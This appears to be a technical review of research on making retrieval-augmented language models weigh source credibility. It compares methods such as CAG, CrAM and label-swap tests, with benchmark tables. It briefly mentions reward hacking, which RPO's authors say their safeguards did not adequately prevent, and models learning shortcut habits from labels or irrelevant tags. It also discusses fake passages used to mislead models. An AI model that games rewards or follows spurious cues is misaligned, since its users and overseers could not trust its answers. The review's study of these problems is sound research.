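A verdict of "supports" means only that a document directly answers the question. The longest prompt includes an instruction to judge what the document says without correcting it. A page that falsely names Hale as the director could therefore count as supporting, and an answer that cites it could count as grounded.

The source-quality label and the conflict type are the parts of the judgement that deal with credibility. Under the longest prompt, government sites, journals, encyclopedias and major news outlets count as high quality, and blogs, forums and social media count as low. Mishra and colleagues caution that the label isn't a credibility ranking of publishers. None of their four main scores measures whether the model gets the label right.

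Only 37 of the 736 test examples involve misinformation, which is also scarce in the training data. Mishra and colleagues break down their results by where the questions came from, not by type of conflict, so the closest thing to a result for one type comes from a group of 100 curated examples, 78 of which involve outdated information. With the 40-word prompt, grounding in that group was between 0.03 and 0.18 before training and between 0.80 and 0.91 afterwards.

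All but one of the misinformation examples are in a group of 508 from web searches, where they barely affect the average. The language models that graded the answers also agreed with human reviewers only 58% of the time on whether an answer handled misinformation properly, barely better than chance. The study is therefore weak evidence about false documents, though it is good evidence that models can learn when to refuse.

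### Naming a source for each answer

Another approach is to train the model to report a disagreement without resolving it. *Adaptive Question Answering* (Shaier, Kobren and Ogren, 2024) used targets that pair each conflicting answer with its source document. In the museum example, the target would be "Finch according to Document 1, and Hale according to Document 2".

Without examples or training, the models Shaier and colleagues started from, which included Llama-2 and Falcon, never cited a document. On ambiguous questions with two right answers, the best of them gave both only 4.3% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this rate by 33.3 percentage points for Llama-2-7B. Shaier and colleagues also made a harder test from HotpotQA, with three conflicting answers to each question and some distracting documents. On this test, the best fine-tuned models gave at least two of the answers 17.3% of the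 time and all three 8.6% of the time.

This target suits the question about Michael Jordan's year of birth, where both answers are correct. It suits the museum question less well, because it gives Hale the same standing as Finch and leaves the reader to weigh them. In several of these datasets, the researchers created the conflict by replacing the original answer, so the model is trained to repeat claims that are probably false, though it names their source.

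Mishra and colleagues score the opposite way, counting an answer as a failure if it attributes the right fact to a document without endorsing it. But the two aims are compatible, since a model could answer that the director is Finch according to the annual report, and add that two less reliable blogs name Hale. Mishra and colleagues already ask for something similar with outdated information, where the model should give the current answer and note which sources are out of date.

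### Learning from bad answers too

SFT only shows the model outputs to imitate. Preference training also shows it outputs to avoid. *Hit-RAG* uses a common form called direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each example pairs a better response *a* with a worse response *b* to the same question and documents. *Hit-RAG* (2026) gives the loss, which for one pair is

*L* = −log σ(β[log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*q*(*b*))])

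Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, *q* is the probability that a frozen copy gives to it, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The two copies are identical at the start, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the number in square brackets becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.41.

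Some of the pairs in *Hit-RAG* contrast a correct answer with a wrong one that relies on an incorrect retrieved text. Training on these pairs penalises the mistake that discounting should prevent. In other pairs, the retrieved information is correct but the worse response contains bad reasoning, which should help keep the model from learning to distrust documents in general. Neither kind of pair indicates which sources deserve trust, though credibility labels would be easy to add to the input.

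*RPO* (2025) applies preference training to conflicts between retrieved text and what the model already believes, and makes evaluating the retrieved text part of answering. It trained only on Natural Questions, and the paper acknowledges that its safeguards against reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended task) were inadequate.

Another problem with RL is that it can reward only what the model already does some of the time. Su and colleagues' method, for example, compares eight responses to the same question. If all eight responses to the museum question name Hale, they are equally wrong, and their scores don't move the model towards Finch. Training on written judgements first might produce enough correct responses for RL to reinforce.

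*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compares the same model before and after RL when its prior knowledge conflicts with noisy evidence. Rules the model had seen often in training were less resistant to contrary evidence, the opposite of what earlier work suggested.

### Does the judgement drive the answer?

A language model writes from left to right, so a judgement can affect only the words that come after it. CAG's explanations start with the high-credibility passage, so the answer is largely fixed before the model comments on the other passages. In the think trace, the judgements come first and could affect the answer. But the training doesn't force the model to rely on them, because the model could also work out the answer directly from the documents.

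Asking a model to judge the passages does not by itself change its answers much. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. It had no special training for this, and models can express distrust of a source and still act on its claims.

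Mishra and colleagues came closer to testing the link by giving their trained models some of the correct judgements in the input. Correct notes on each document raised grounding by 0.047 on average, and grounding improved for every model and prompt. The share of right answers rose by 0.026, but not consistently enough to rule out chance. Giving the models the correct conflict type slightly improved their handling of the conflict (by 0.013) and had no clear effect on anything else.

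Neither kind of help changed the average accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by more than 0.004. That decision was already right at least 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. But the models' own verdicts were correct on only 74% to 87% of documents, and supplying the correct verdicts didn't improve the decision, so the decision may not depend closely on what the model writes about each document.

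A more direct test would be to edit the judgement after the model writes it but before it writes its plan, since the plan already contains the answer. Suppose the model marks the museum's annual report as high quality and both blogs as low. The tester changes "high" to "low" and lets the model continue. If the model relies on its written judgement, it should now lean towards Hale, because two low-quality sources outnumber one. If it still answers Finch just as readily, the label probably didn't affect the answer.

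## Does the training beat prompting, reranking and dropping doubtful passages?

On general factual questions, CAG beats every simpler method that Pan and colleagues tried. It scores far higher than models of its own size, but its lead over the best larger models is much smaller. Its scores depend heavily on accurate labels. Some later methods that need no fine-tuning have higher reported scores than CAG, but mostly on metrics that penalise its long answers.

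### Results on open-domain questions

Pan and colleagues tested CAG on five sets of open-domain questions, which can be about any topic: HotpotQA, 2WikiMHQA, ASQA, MuSiQue and RGB. MuSiQue's questions need facts from several passages, and RGB tests how well models cope with noisy search results. Most of the passages are distractors, with a noise ratio of up to 90% on MuSiQue.

The table compares the training with several alternatives. One puts the same labels in an untrained model's prompt. Reranking moves the most relevant passages to the front. Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to reason in writing about each passage's content and credibility before answering. The table also includes the control model, which was trained without labels or explanations. ChatGPT refers to a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Scores are exact match (EM) percentages.

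| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMHQA | MuSiQue | ASQA | RGB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, passages only | 28.0 | 31.2 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 75.3 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, reranking | 30.2 | 37.6 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 39.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, labels | 37.6 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 39.4 | 71.3 | 36.0 |
| Control, labels | 37.2 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 30.5 | 66.3 | 37.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, reranking | 42.2 | 50.4 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 |
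| ChatGPT, labels | 42.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 80.7 | 45.1 |
| ChatGPT, labels and chain of thought | 46.0 | 39.8 | 26.2 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 49.0 |
| CAG-7B, labels | 50.9 | 57.8 | 34.0 | 49.6 | 89.7 | 56.4 |

LLaMA-2-7B is the fairest comparison for CAG-7B, which was trained from it. Adding labels without training raised LLaMA-2-7B's average by only half a point and nearly halved its score on 2WikiMHQA. Reranking raised the average by about 4 points. The order and the labels are both based on relevance in these datasets, so the untrained model could use the order of the passages but made little use of the labels. After training on labels and explanations, CAG-7B scored about 20 points higher than the untrained model with labels.

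The lead over the best rival on each set is much smaller: 7.2 points on 2WikiMHQA (over Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with chain of thought), 4.9 on HotpotQA, 2.0 on MuSiQue, 1.4 on RGB and 0.2 on ASQA. The last three gaps could be due to chance. This comparison favors the rivals, because it picks the best of more than 30 combinations of model and method for each set, and no single combination does this well on all of them. Still, a model ten times the size with reranked passages comes within about 7 points of the trained model on average, and it needs no labels.

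The training helps most when the passages are bad. On RGB, with a noise ratio of 0.2, ChatGPT with labels scored 97.3% and CAG-7B scored 96.3%. At 0.8, the setting in the table, ChatGPT's score fell by 16.6 points and CAG-7B's by 6.6.

### Dropping the low passages

The obvious way to handle a passage labeled unreliable is to remove it from the model's input. Pan and colleagues tried this with seven models on all seven test sets, including those with outdated news (EvolvingTempQA) and fake news (NewsPollutedQA).

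| Question set | LLaMA-2-7B, low passages dropped | Best rival, low passages dropped | CAG-7B, all passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.8 (LLaMA-2-70B) | 50.9 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 30.6 | 35.6 (LLaMA-2-13B) | 57.8 |
| MuSiQue | 17.8 | 31.7 (LLaMA-2-70B) | 34.0 |
| ASQA | 39.0 | 47.7 (LLaMA-2-70B) | 49.6 |
| RGB | 71.0 | 84.0 (LLaMA-2-70B) | 89.7 |
| EvolvingTempQA | 61.0 | 80.0 (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 82.6 |
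| NewsPollutedQA | 19.2 | 40.8 (control) | 44.2 |

CAG-7B scores highest in every row, but its lead varies widely. The 22-point gap on 2WikiMHQA probably arises because dropping passages loses information. Dropping a passage labeled low does little harm if it only contradicts a better one. In the museum example, ignoring both blogs only moved the probability of Finch from 0.86 to 0.90. But if the passage is the only source of a fact the answer needs, dropping it makes the question unanswerable from the documents. Suppose each needed passage independently has a 15% chance of getting a low label by mistake. A question that needs two passages keeps both with probability 0.85², or 0.72, and one that needs four keeps all four with probability 0.52.

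ChatGPT's scores fit this account. It scored 36.8% on 2WikiMHQA when given every passage without labels, but 32.3% without the low-credibility passages. On MuSiQue, the same change lowered its score from 19.4% to 15.0%. LLaMA-2-70B's score also fell on 2WikiMHQA, by 7.4 points, but rose by 6.1 points on MuSiQue, perhaps because the benefit of removing so many distractors outweighed the loss of some facts.

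A stricter version keeps only the two most relevant passages for HotpotQA and 2WikiMHQA, and the top five for MuSiQue. It improved LLaMA-2-13B's scores on all three sets, but the highest, 40.8% on 2WikiMHQA, was still 17 points below CAG-7B's.

Dropping low-credibility passages works well on time-sensitive questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 80.0% when they were dropped and 67.9% when they were kept and labelled. ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B also scored 10 to 15 points higher with dropping than with labels. An old article about a different recall doesn't help answer a question about this week's recall, so dropping it loses little useful information. CAG-7B's lead over Mistral is 2.6 points, or about 8 of the 321 questions, which could easily be luck.

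The fake-news row is harder to believe. Every fake article had a low label, so dropping should have left the model with genuine reporting and made the questions no harder. But ChatGPT scored 29.1%, barely better than guessing among the four options, compared with 40.8% when it saw the fake articles with their labels. Perhaps some genuine articles also got low labels for weak relevance, or the scoring missed correct answers in an unexpected form. Either way, this row is weak evidence about dropping.

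### How much depends on the labels

Labels based on relevance are often wrong about which passages matter. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by replacing SPLADE's labels with gold labels, which mark the supporting evidence high and everything else low.

| Question set | CAG-7B, SPLADE labels | CAG-7B, gold labels | CAG-13B, SPLADE labels | CAG-13B, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
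| 2WikiMHQA | 56.2 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 65.6 |
| ASQA | 49.6 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 46.6 | 61.0 | 50.7 | 61.0 |

On MuSiQue, replacing the SPLADE labels with gold labels raises CAG-7B's score by 28.6 points. That is more than the 20.0 points that training added over giving LLaMA-2-7B the same SPLADE labels. With gold labels, the larger model also no longer scores higher on average. Scores on ASQA hardly change, possibly because each question has only five passages, which leaves less room for better labels to help.

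(The paper's figures aren't fully consistent. Its main results give CAG-7B 57.8% on 2WikiMHQA with SPLADE labels, and the 52.5% they give CAG-13B on ASQA is the gold-label score in this table. These differences are too small to matter here.)

However, the gold-label scores don't show that CAG is still needed when labels are good. The reason for keeping passages marked low was that labels are imprecise. If the labels were perfect, dropping those passages would leave exactly the supporting evidence, and an untrained model might then do just as well. The paper compares CAG with dropping only under SPLADE's labels, so the gold-label scores show only that CAG can follow good labels.

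### Is the comparison fair?

CAG trained on HotpotQA questions other than the test questions, but with the same style and method of choosing distractors, which gives it an advantage over models that never trained on HotpotQA. This probably isn't the main reason for its lead, because CAG-7B also beat the control, which trained on the same questions as CAG. It won by 13.7 points on HotpotQA but by more than 23 on 2WikiMHQA and RGB, neither of which was in the training data.

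Answer length is a bigger worry, because EM favours longer outputs. On ASQA, Pan and colleagues also report Rouge-L, which measures how closely an output's wording follows a reference answer and so rewards extra text less. CAG-7B scored 39.3 on it. With labels in the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B scored 39.7, Mistral-7B-Instruct 39.2 and Vicuna-7B 38.5. CAG-7B's outputs averaged 94 words, compared with 50 to 65 for these models, so it has no clear lead over them on ASQA once the measure takes length into account. It still improves on its own base model, which scored 34.2.

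Chain-of-thought prompting also encourages longer outputs, so on the other sets it partly tests whether length explains CAG's lead. It raised ChatGPT's average by 4 points over labels alone, but lowered LLaMA-2-13B's score on four of the five sets. Longer outputs therefore don't guarantee a higher score, though they may account for some of CAG's lead.

The untrained models may also have been capable of more. *CrEst* used the same 500 HotpotQA questions and the same kind of scoring, but its Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 43.0% before any remedy, compared with 28.8% in Pan and colleagues' test. Different model versions or prompts could explain this, but the 14-point gap is larger than CAG's lead over many of its rivals. When *CrEst* added estimated credibility levels to several prompts and chose among the resulting answers by a vote-like method, the same model reached 50.0%, close to the 50.2%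 scored by the version of CAG trained from Mistral-7B. The set-ups differed, so these two scores can't show which method is better, but they do suggest that Pan and colleagues' baselines were somewhat weak.

### Turning down attention instead of training

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, leave the model's weights alone and reduce the attention it pays to low-credibility passages while it writes. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on the words before it. Deng and colleagues first find the heads that do most to produce wrong answers when a false passage is present. In those heads, they multiply the attention on each passage by

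(*s* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where *s* is that passage's credibility score, and then rescale the attention so that it still sums to one.

They tested this on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with four Wikipedia passages and one fake news story written by GPT-3.5. In the ideal setting, genuine passages score 10 and the fake scores 1. The formula then gives the fake a multiplier of zero, so the chosen heads give it no attention, though the other heads can still attend to it. The table shows results on TriviaQA. The standard for "correct" is stricter than in CAG's tests, because the output has to match the answer, not just contain it.

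| Model | Fake present, no labels | Fake present, labels in prompt | Fake present, CrAM | Fake removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 25.0 | 27.4 | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.0 | 23.1 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.8 | 53.5 | 64.4 | 64.3 |

The last column shows results with the fake removed, as perfect dropping would do, a comparison missing from CAG's test with gold labels. Removal did about as well as CrAM on TriviaQA, but CrAM did better by 1.5 to 4.7 points on Natural Questions. Many of the fakes there named the right answer in order to deny it, so the model could pick it up from them. When Deng and colleagues masked those mentions, in an experiment reported in the longer version of *CrAM* (2024), removal beat CrAM in four of six comparisons. These results give little reason to use a more complex method than removal when the labels are perfect.

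The choice between methods is less obvious when the credibility labels are estimated. When GPT-3.5 scored the passages, dropping those below a threshold gave Llama-3-8B 57.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 49.5% for putting the scores in the prompt and 62.2% for CrAM. CrAM beat dropping by 1.4 to 4.5 points across the three models and both question sets. Dropping always beat prompting, by as much as 34 points for Llama-2-13B.

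Deng and colleagues also compared CrAM directly with CAG-13B, using Llama-2-13B for both. CrAM had the higher F1 whether one, two or three fake passages were added to the four genuine ones. F1 here measures the word overlap between the output and the correct answer, so a correct answer scores lower when it comes with an explanation. If the right answer is "Finch" and the output is a 20-word sentence that includes "Finch", precision is 1/20, recall is 1, and F1 is only 0.095. CAG learned to write explanations, so its lower F1 may be due only to those extra words.

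The appendix to *CrAM* makes a fairer comparison by counting any output that contains the right answer. CrAM still came out ahead "in most situations", which is evidence that fine-tuning isn't necessary. However, CrAM used 100 examples from each question set to find its attention heads and another 100 to decide how many to change, so it was fitted to these questions and this style of fake passage, while CAG got no such adjustment. CrAM also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models that are only available through a company's service.

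### Checking individual claims

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) break passages into short factual claims, score each claim for relevance and credibility, and give the model chains of the best claims. They compared this method with CAG-7B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMHQA and MuSiQue, adding one fake passage per question.

With ideal scores, CAG-7B got 5.8%, 3.8% and 1.2%, while ReliableRAG, with Llama-2-7B writing the answers, got 45.4%, 40.6% and 25.4%. With estimated scores, CAG-7B fell to 4.7%, 3.7% and 0.7%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 50.9% that CAG-7B scored on HotpotQA in Pan and colleagues' test. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low results to CAG-7B's trouble following instructions and its long explanations. Their F1 scores are closer (21.5 for CAG-7B and 59.1 for ReliableRAG on HotpotQA) but also penalise length, and they don't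 report how often CAG-7B's output contained the right answer. The comparison therefore shows that CAG is a poor choice when a system needs a two-word answer, but it provides very little evidence about which passages CAG relies on.

Labelling passages in an ordinary prompt with ideal credibility scores undid nearly all the damage a fake passage did to Llama-3-8B, without any training. The model scored 19.3% on HotpotQA with the fake passage and no labels, 48.4% with the labels added, and 49.9% with no fake passage. Gemma-7B shows the same pattern. Mistral-7B went from 18.5% to 45.1%, well above the 36.3% it scored with no fake passage, so the labelled prompt must have helped it in some other way too. Prompting also beat CrAM in six of nine combinations of model and question set, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues had found on simpler questions.

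Accurate scores matter here as well. Jiang and colleagues used a language model, GLM-4-Flash, to estimate them. It would score a random genuine passage above a random fake one about 86% of the time (counting ties as half). For individual claims, the figure was only 67%. When estimated scores replaced ideal ones, Llama-3-8B's prompting result on HotpotQA fell from 48.4% to 38.5%, and ReliableRAG's fell from 53.4% to 40.3%.

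### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2023 and 2024, and elaborate training seems to matter less as models improve. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of training models to cope with noisy passages. On average over four question sets, the best method beat the worst by 11.1 points for Llama-2-7B and by 7.8 for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B, training on one randomly chosen search result per question came within a point of the best method and still beat no training by 13.5 points. However, the passages had no credibility labels, and the noise was mostly irrelevant text.

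Newer models do respond to information about sources. Schuster and colleagues found that 13 open models tend to favour government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media when documents conflict. But repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference, so naming the source in the prompt isn't a reliable fix.

The closest test of current models is by Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*. They gave 13 models 300 scenarios in which two sources disagree, along with a record of how often each source's past reports were right. In separate requests, they asked the models to identify the source with the better record and to choose which report to believe. They then swapped the two sources' records and measured how much the choices changed.

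The eight largest models each identified the better source at least 98% of the time, but they differed widely in how much the sources' track records affected their choices. Swapping the records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Kimi-K2.6's by 88, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0. These scenarios have no single right answer, so a small effect isn't necessarily a mistake, but a model that can identify the better source and never acts on it is hardly weighing the evidence. "High" and "low" labels might also be easier to follow than the track records used here.

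Better instructions close some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues took prompts that already set out the evidence in a structured list and added a rule for weighing it. This increased the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but a 9-billion-parameter one showed no comparable increase. A sentence or two in the prompt can therefore achieve part of what took Pan and colleagues thousands of training examples. None of these studies fine-tunes a current model on credibility labels. Such training could greatly increase Qwen3.8-27B's sensitivity to track records in this test, but it could not increase GPT-6 Sol's.

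## Does the trained model weigh the evidence or follow the label?

The published results don't settle this for CAG. Pan and colleagues report no test that swaps the labels, and none designed around low-credibility passages that are correct. The closest evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who tested fact-checking models by swapping high and low labels without changing the text. Most verdicts stayed the same in most tests, but between 4% and 50% of the confident ones changed, depending on the model and the test. RL training made the larger Qwen model change its verdicts more often. Whether such a change is a mistake depends on the evidence, and Su and Pan disagree about how models should use labels.

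### How a label becomes a shortcut

If the passage labeled "High credibility" is always right in training, a model can answer every training question correctly by copying the answer from that passage. Copying is probably easier to learn than weighing evidence, because the label always has the same wording, while good evidence varies from passage to passage.

If the passage labeled low-credibility were right in 200 out of 1,000 conflicts, a model that always followed the label would answer 800 correctly. It could do better only if something in the text, such as a date or a quoted document, distinguished the other 200.

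Pan and colleagues' gold labels are high only for the supporting evidence, so a model can always find that evidence by following the labels. CAG-7B's large gain on MuSiQue with those labels therefore doesn't show whether it weighs the evidence or just follows the label.

RL can teach the same sort of habit when the reward depends only on the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web index entry on every factual question. After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of simple maths problems that carried the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was almost the same either way (83.0% and 84.4%), so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the habit.

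Tags that suggested computer code had a much weaker effect when paired with the factual questions, raising unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. A model seems to learn a cue more easily when the cue's meaning fits the behaviour. "Low credibility" fits disbelief very well, so a model may need little training to reject a claim because of the label alone.

### What happens when the labels change places

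In their test, Su and colleagues give the model a claim and a set of evidence passages, each with its website and a trust label (HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN). The model gives a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. It also gives a confidence from 0 to 1 and indicates whether it needs more search, though no search follows. They then swap the HIGH and LOW labels and run the model again. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between the two runs comes from the labels.

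Of the 1,584 claims, 984 come from AVeriTeC (real-world claims with web evidence), 400 from CONFACT (claims whose sources often conflict) and 200 from SciFact (scientific claims). A changed verdict counts only if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two runs. Su and colleagues classify a change between "supports" and "refutes" as a reversal, and a change to or from "not enough" as an abstention.

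The goal is for the text to decide the verdict, and for the labels to affect only the confidence and the request for more search. Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and the exception was a group of only 10 pairs. The verdicts were less stable. The table gives results on AVeriTeC, with a prompt that explains the labels but doesn't tell the model how to use them. The middle columns show percentages of confident verdicts, and the last shows the average change, in percentage points, where the swap turned HIGH sources into LOW ones.

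| Model | Verdict changed | Reversed | To or from "not enough" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 8.9 | 1.9 | 7.0 | −7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 | −11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | 15.0 | 2.6 | 12.5 | −12.4 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 17.7 | −14.3 |

Across all datasets and prompts, the Qwen3 models changed 3.8% to 22.6% of their confident verdicts. Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker trained with RL, changed 15.8% to 50.0%. Su and colleagues ran Veri-R1 with their own prompt instead of the one it was built for, so its figures may overstate how often it changes verdicts in normal use.

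The 49 out of 50 result shows only the direction of the change in confidence. If a source's accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, an ideal reader relying on it alone would lose 35 points of confidence. Qwen3-8B's confidence fell by 11 points. The labels have no stated accuracy, so that drop isn't necessarily too small, but the test can't show that the model gives the labels the right weight.

The test is also poor at detecting a model that just follows the best label, because only 252 of the 1,584 claims have both HIGH and LOW sources. For most of the others, every HIGH source becomes LOW, so there is no newly promoted source to follow. CONFACT is the most useful dataset for this question, since 167 of its 400 claims have both kinds. With the neutral prompt, the Qwen3 models changed only 4.4% to 6.7% of their confident verdicts on CONFACT. Even if all those changes fell on claims with both kinds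 of source, they would affect about 11% to 16% of such claims, assuming the confident verdicts are spread evenly. So these models don't just adopt the view of whichever source has the higher label. They may even use the labels too little when sources conflict.

A changed verdict can also be an improvement. One claim was that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The evidence included a Facebook passage, labeled LOW, in which the church's senior pastor referred to social distancing. Qwen3-4B after RL judged that the evidence supported the claim, with a confidence of 0.95. When the label became HIGH, it correctly judged that the evidence refuted the claim, again with a confidence of 0.95. The passage counts against the claim, so trusting it more should move the verdict toward refuted. It is strange that the model first judged the claim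 supported, and that it was equally confident both times.

On average, the swap did little harm to accuracy. For the same model, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 45.2% on supported claims, stayed almost the same on refuted claims, and rose from 66.2% to 68.5% on undecided ones.

A second prompt told the model to let the content decide the verdict, but the share of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen3-4B after RL on AVeriTeC, the share rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Abstentions made up 18.6 of those 20.0 points, partly because the prompt also advised against committing to a verdict when only low-trust evidence was available. Reversals fell slightly, from 1.9% to 1.4%.

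### Why did RL training make the larger model less stable?

The reward in Su and colleagues' RL training was

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(verdict) + 0.5 × *R*(evidence)

None of these terms depends on the trust labels. Yet training raised Qwen3-8B's share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0% on AVeriTeC, and raised it in all 30 combinations of training run, dataset and prompt. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. At 4B, the effect was small and was sometimes an increase, sometimes a decrease.

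The training data is the most obvious possible cause, because every claim in it with a LOW source had the verdict "refutes". This seems to be an accident of how the claims were divided. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built CONFACT with 486 false claims and 125 true ones. Su and colleagues used 400 of these for testing and 211 for training. All 211 are false, so all 125 true claims must have gone into the test set. The other 100 training claims are from SciFact, and the overall proportions imply that none of them is refuted. A model could therefore have identified every refuted claim by its lack of scientific abstracts, without looking at the source labels.

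But this correlation doesn't fit the change that training produced. A model that had learned "LOW means refuted" should switch from "supports" to "refutes" when its sources become LOW. Those switches are reversals, and reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase was in abstentions, which rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. In the training data, every claim with the verdict "not enough" had only HIGH sources, so nothing in the data linked LOW with abstaining.

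A more likely explanation is that training made the model more willing to abstain in general. Undecided claims were sampled 30% of the time in training, and the share of "not enough" verdicts rose from 16% to 26%. A model that is closer to abstaining will switch to "not enough" more easily when a label changes. Su and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their result is good evidence that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't prevent a model from depending on labels, but weaker evidence that the model learned the particular shortcut in its training data.

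### Training on both versions of the labels

Su and colleagues' remedy is to train on each claim under both labelings, with the same correct verdict for both. This leaves the reward unchanged, and nothing in it stops the model's confidence from responding to the labels. RL compares each response only with others for the same version of the claim, so responses to an easier labeling don't crowd out responses to a harder one.

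The table shows the percentage of confident AVeriTeC verdicts that changed with the neutral prompt. Training used only the swap of HIGH and LOW, so the other two changes were new to the model.

| Model | Change to the labels | Ordinary RL | RL on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HIGH and LOW exchanged | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | HIGH and MEDIUM lowered one level | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | All set to UNKNOWN | 7.9 | 6.5 |
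| Qwen3-8B | HIGH and LOW exchanged | 15.0 | 14.7 |

At 4B, the improvements for exchanging and removing the labels are statistically clear, but the one for lowering them could be due to chance. Exchanging the labels also changed clearly fewer verdicts on CONFACT (2.9%, down from 4.4%), but not on SciFact. Accuracy didn't suffer, and confidence still responded to the labels about as strongly as before. The transfer to label removal is the best sign that the model learned something more general than how to handle exchanged labels.

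The effect is small, though. On AVeriTeC, about six fewer verdicts change per run, out of 984 claims, and the 4B result is based on three training runs. The reduction comes entirely from abstentions, while reversals stayed at 1.9%. All 29 of the claims whose verdicts changed most persistently under ordinary RL still changed in at least one of the new runs. The training seems to help with borderline cases, where the model now more often keeps its verdict and lowers its confidence.

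At 8B, Su and colleagues found no detectable effect. The estimated change was −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +1.3, so either some harm or a benefit as large as the one at 4B is possible. The 8B training used a quarter of the original learning rate, which had made training unstable, and the lower rate may have reduced how much the model learned.

Rewarding the desired behaviour directly worked less well. Su and colleagues tried a bonus for giving the same correct verdict under both sets of labels, with a penalty for giving different ones. On its own, the bonus didn't reduce changed verdicts on AVeriTeC at any of the strengths tried. Yang and Zhang's team had more success with their irrelevant tags, where penalising unnecessary searches almost eliminated them. But it is much harder to judge how much a label should matter than to tell from a maths problem that no search is needed.

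### What should a label be allowed to change?

Su and colleagues argue that the model should base its verdict on the content because labels can be wrong or altered. They add that this has no drawback, since the model can still express its doubts through its confidence and its request for more search. Pan and colleagues instead want the model to favour the answer that highly credible passages support when passages contradict each other. They suggest, for example, that an organisation could label its private data as highly credible so that it prevails over public sources.

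Some evidence supports Pan's side. Ge and colleagues gave untrained models expert ratings of each source alongside the conflicting passages in CONFACT. The F1 score, averaged over true and false claims, rose from 66.1 to 68.0 for LLaMA-3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral. (Accuracy is a poor guide because answering "no" to everything would score 79.5%.) When they instead used the ratings to choose which passages to give the models, F1 fell below the original scores, to 62.8 and 67.8. A credible source may contain nothing useful about the claim, so credibility ratings seem more helpful alongside the text than as a filter.

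The odds calculation shows when each view is right. Suppose again that Finch and Hale are the only candidates for director of the Corran Museum, that sources are independent, and that a passage labeled high is right with probability 0.9, one labeled medium with 0.7 and one labeled low with 0.55. The table gives the probability that Finch is the director before and after swapping the high and low labels. The reader starts with no preference except in the last row.

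| Evidence | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| One high passage for Finch | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Two high passages for Finch | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| One high for Finch, one low for Hale | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| One high for Finch, one medium for Hale | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| One high for Finch, reader initially 3 to 1 for Hale | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Finch stays ahead in the top two rows. All the evidence there favors Finch, so lowering its credibility weakens the case for Finch without creating one for Hale. A reversal would be a mistake, as Su and colleagues hold.

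Whether the model should abstain depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining scores zero. The model should then answer only when its probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the model should answer "Finch" before the swap and abstain after it. If *c* is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and it should answer both times. Su and colleagues accept that such abstentions might be useful in a system that passes doubtful claims to human fact-checkers. Their stricter rule makes sense if whoever uses the verdict also sees the confidence. CAG gives the user only written text, so any doubt has to appear in the answer itself.

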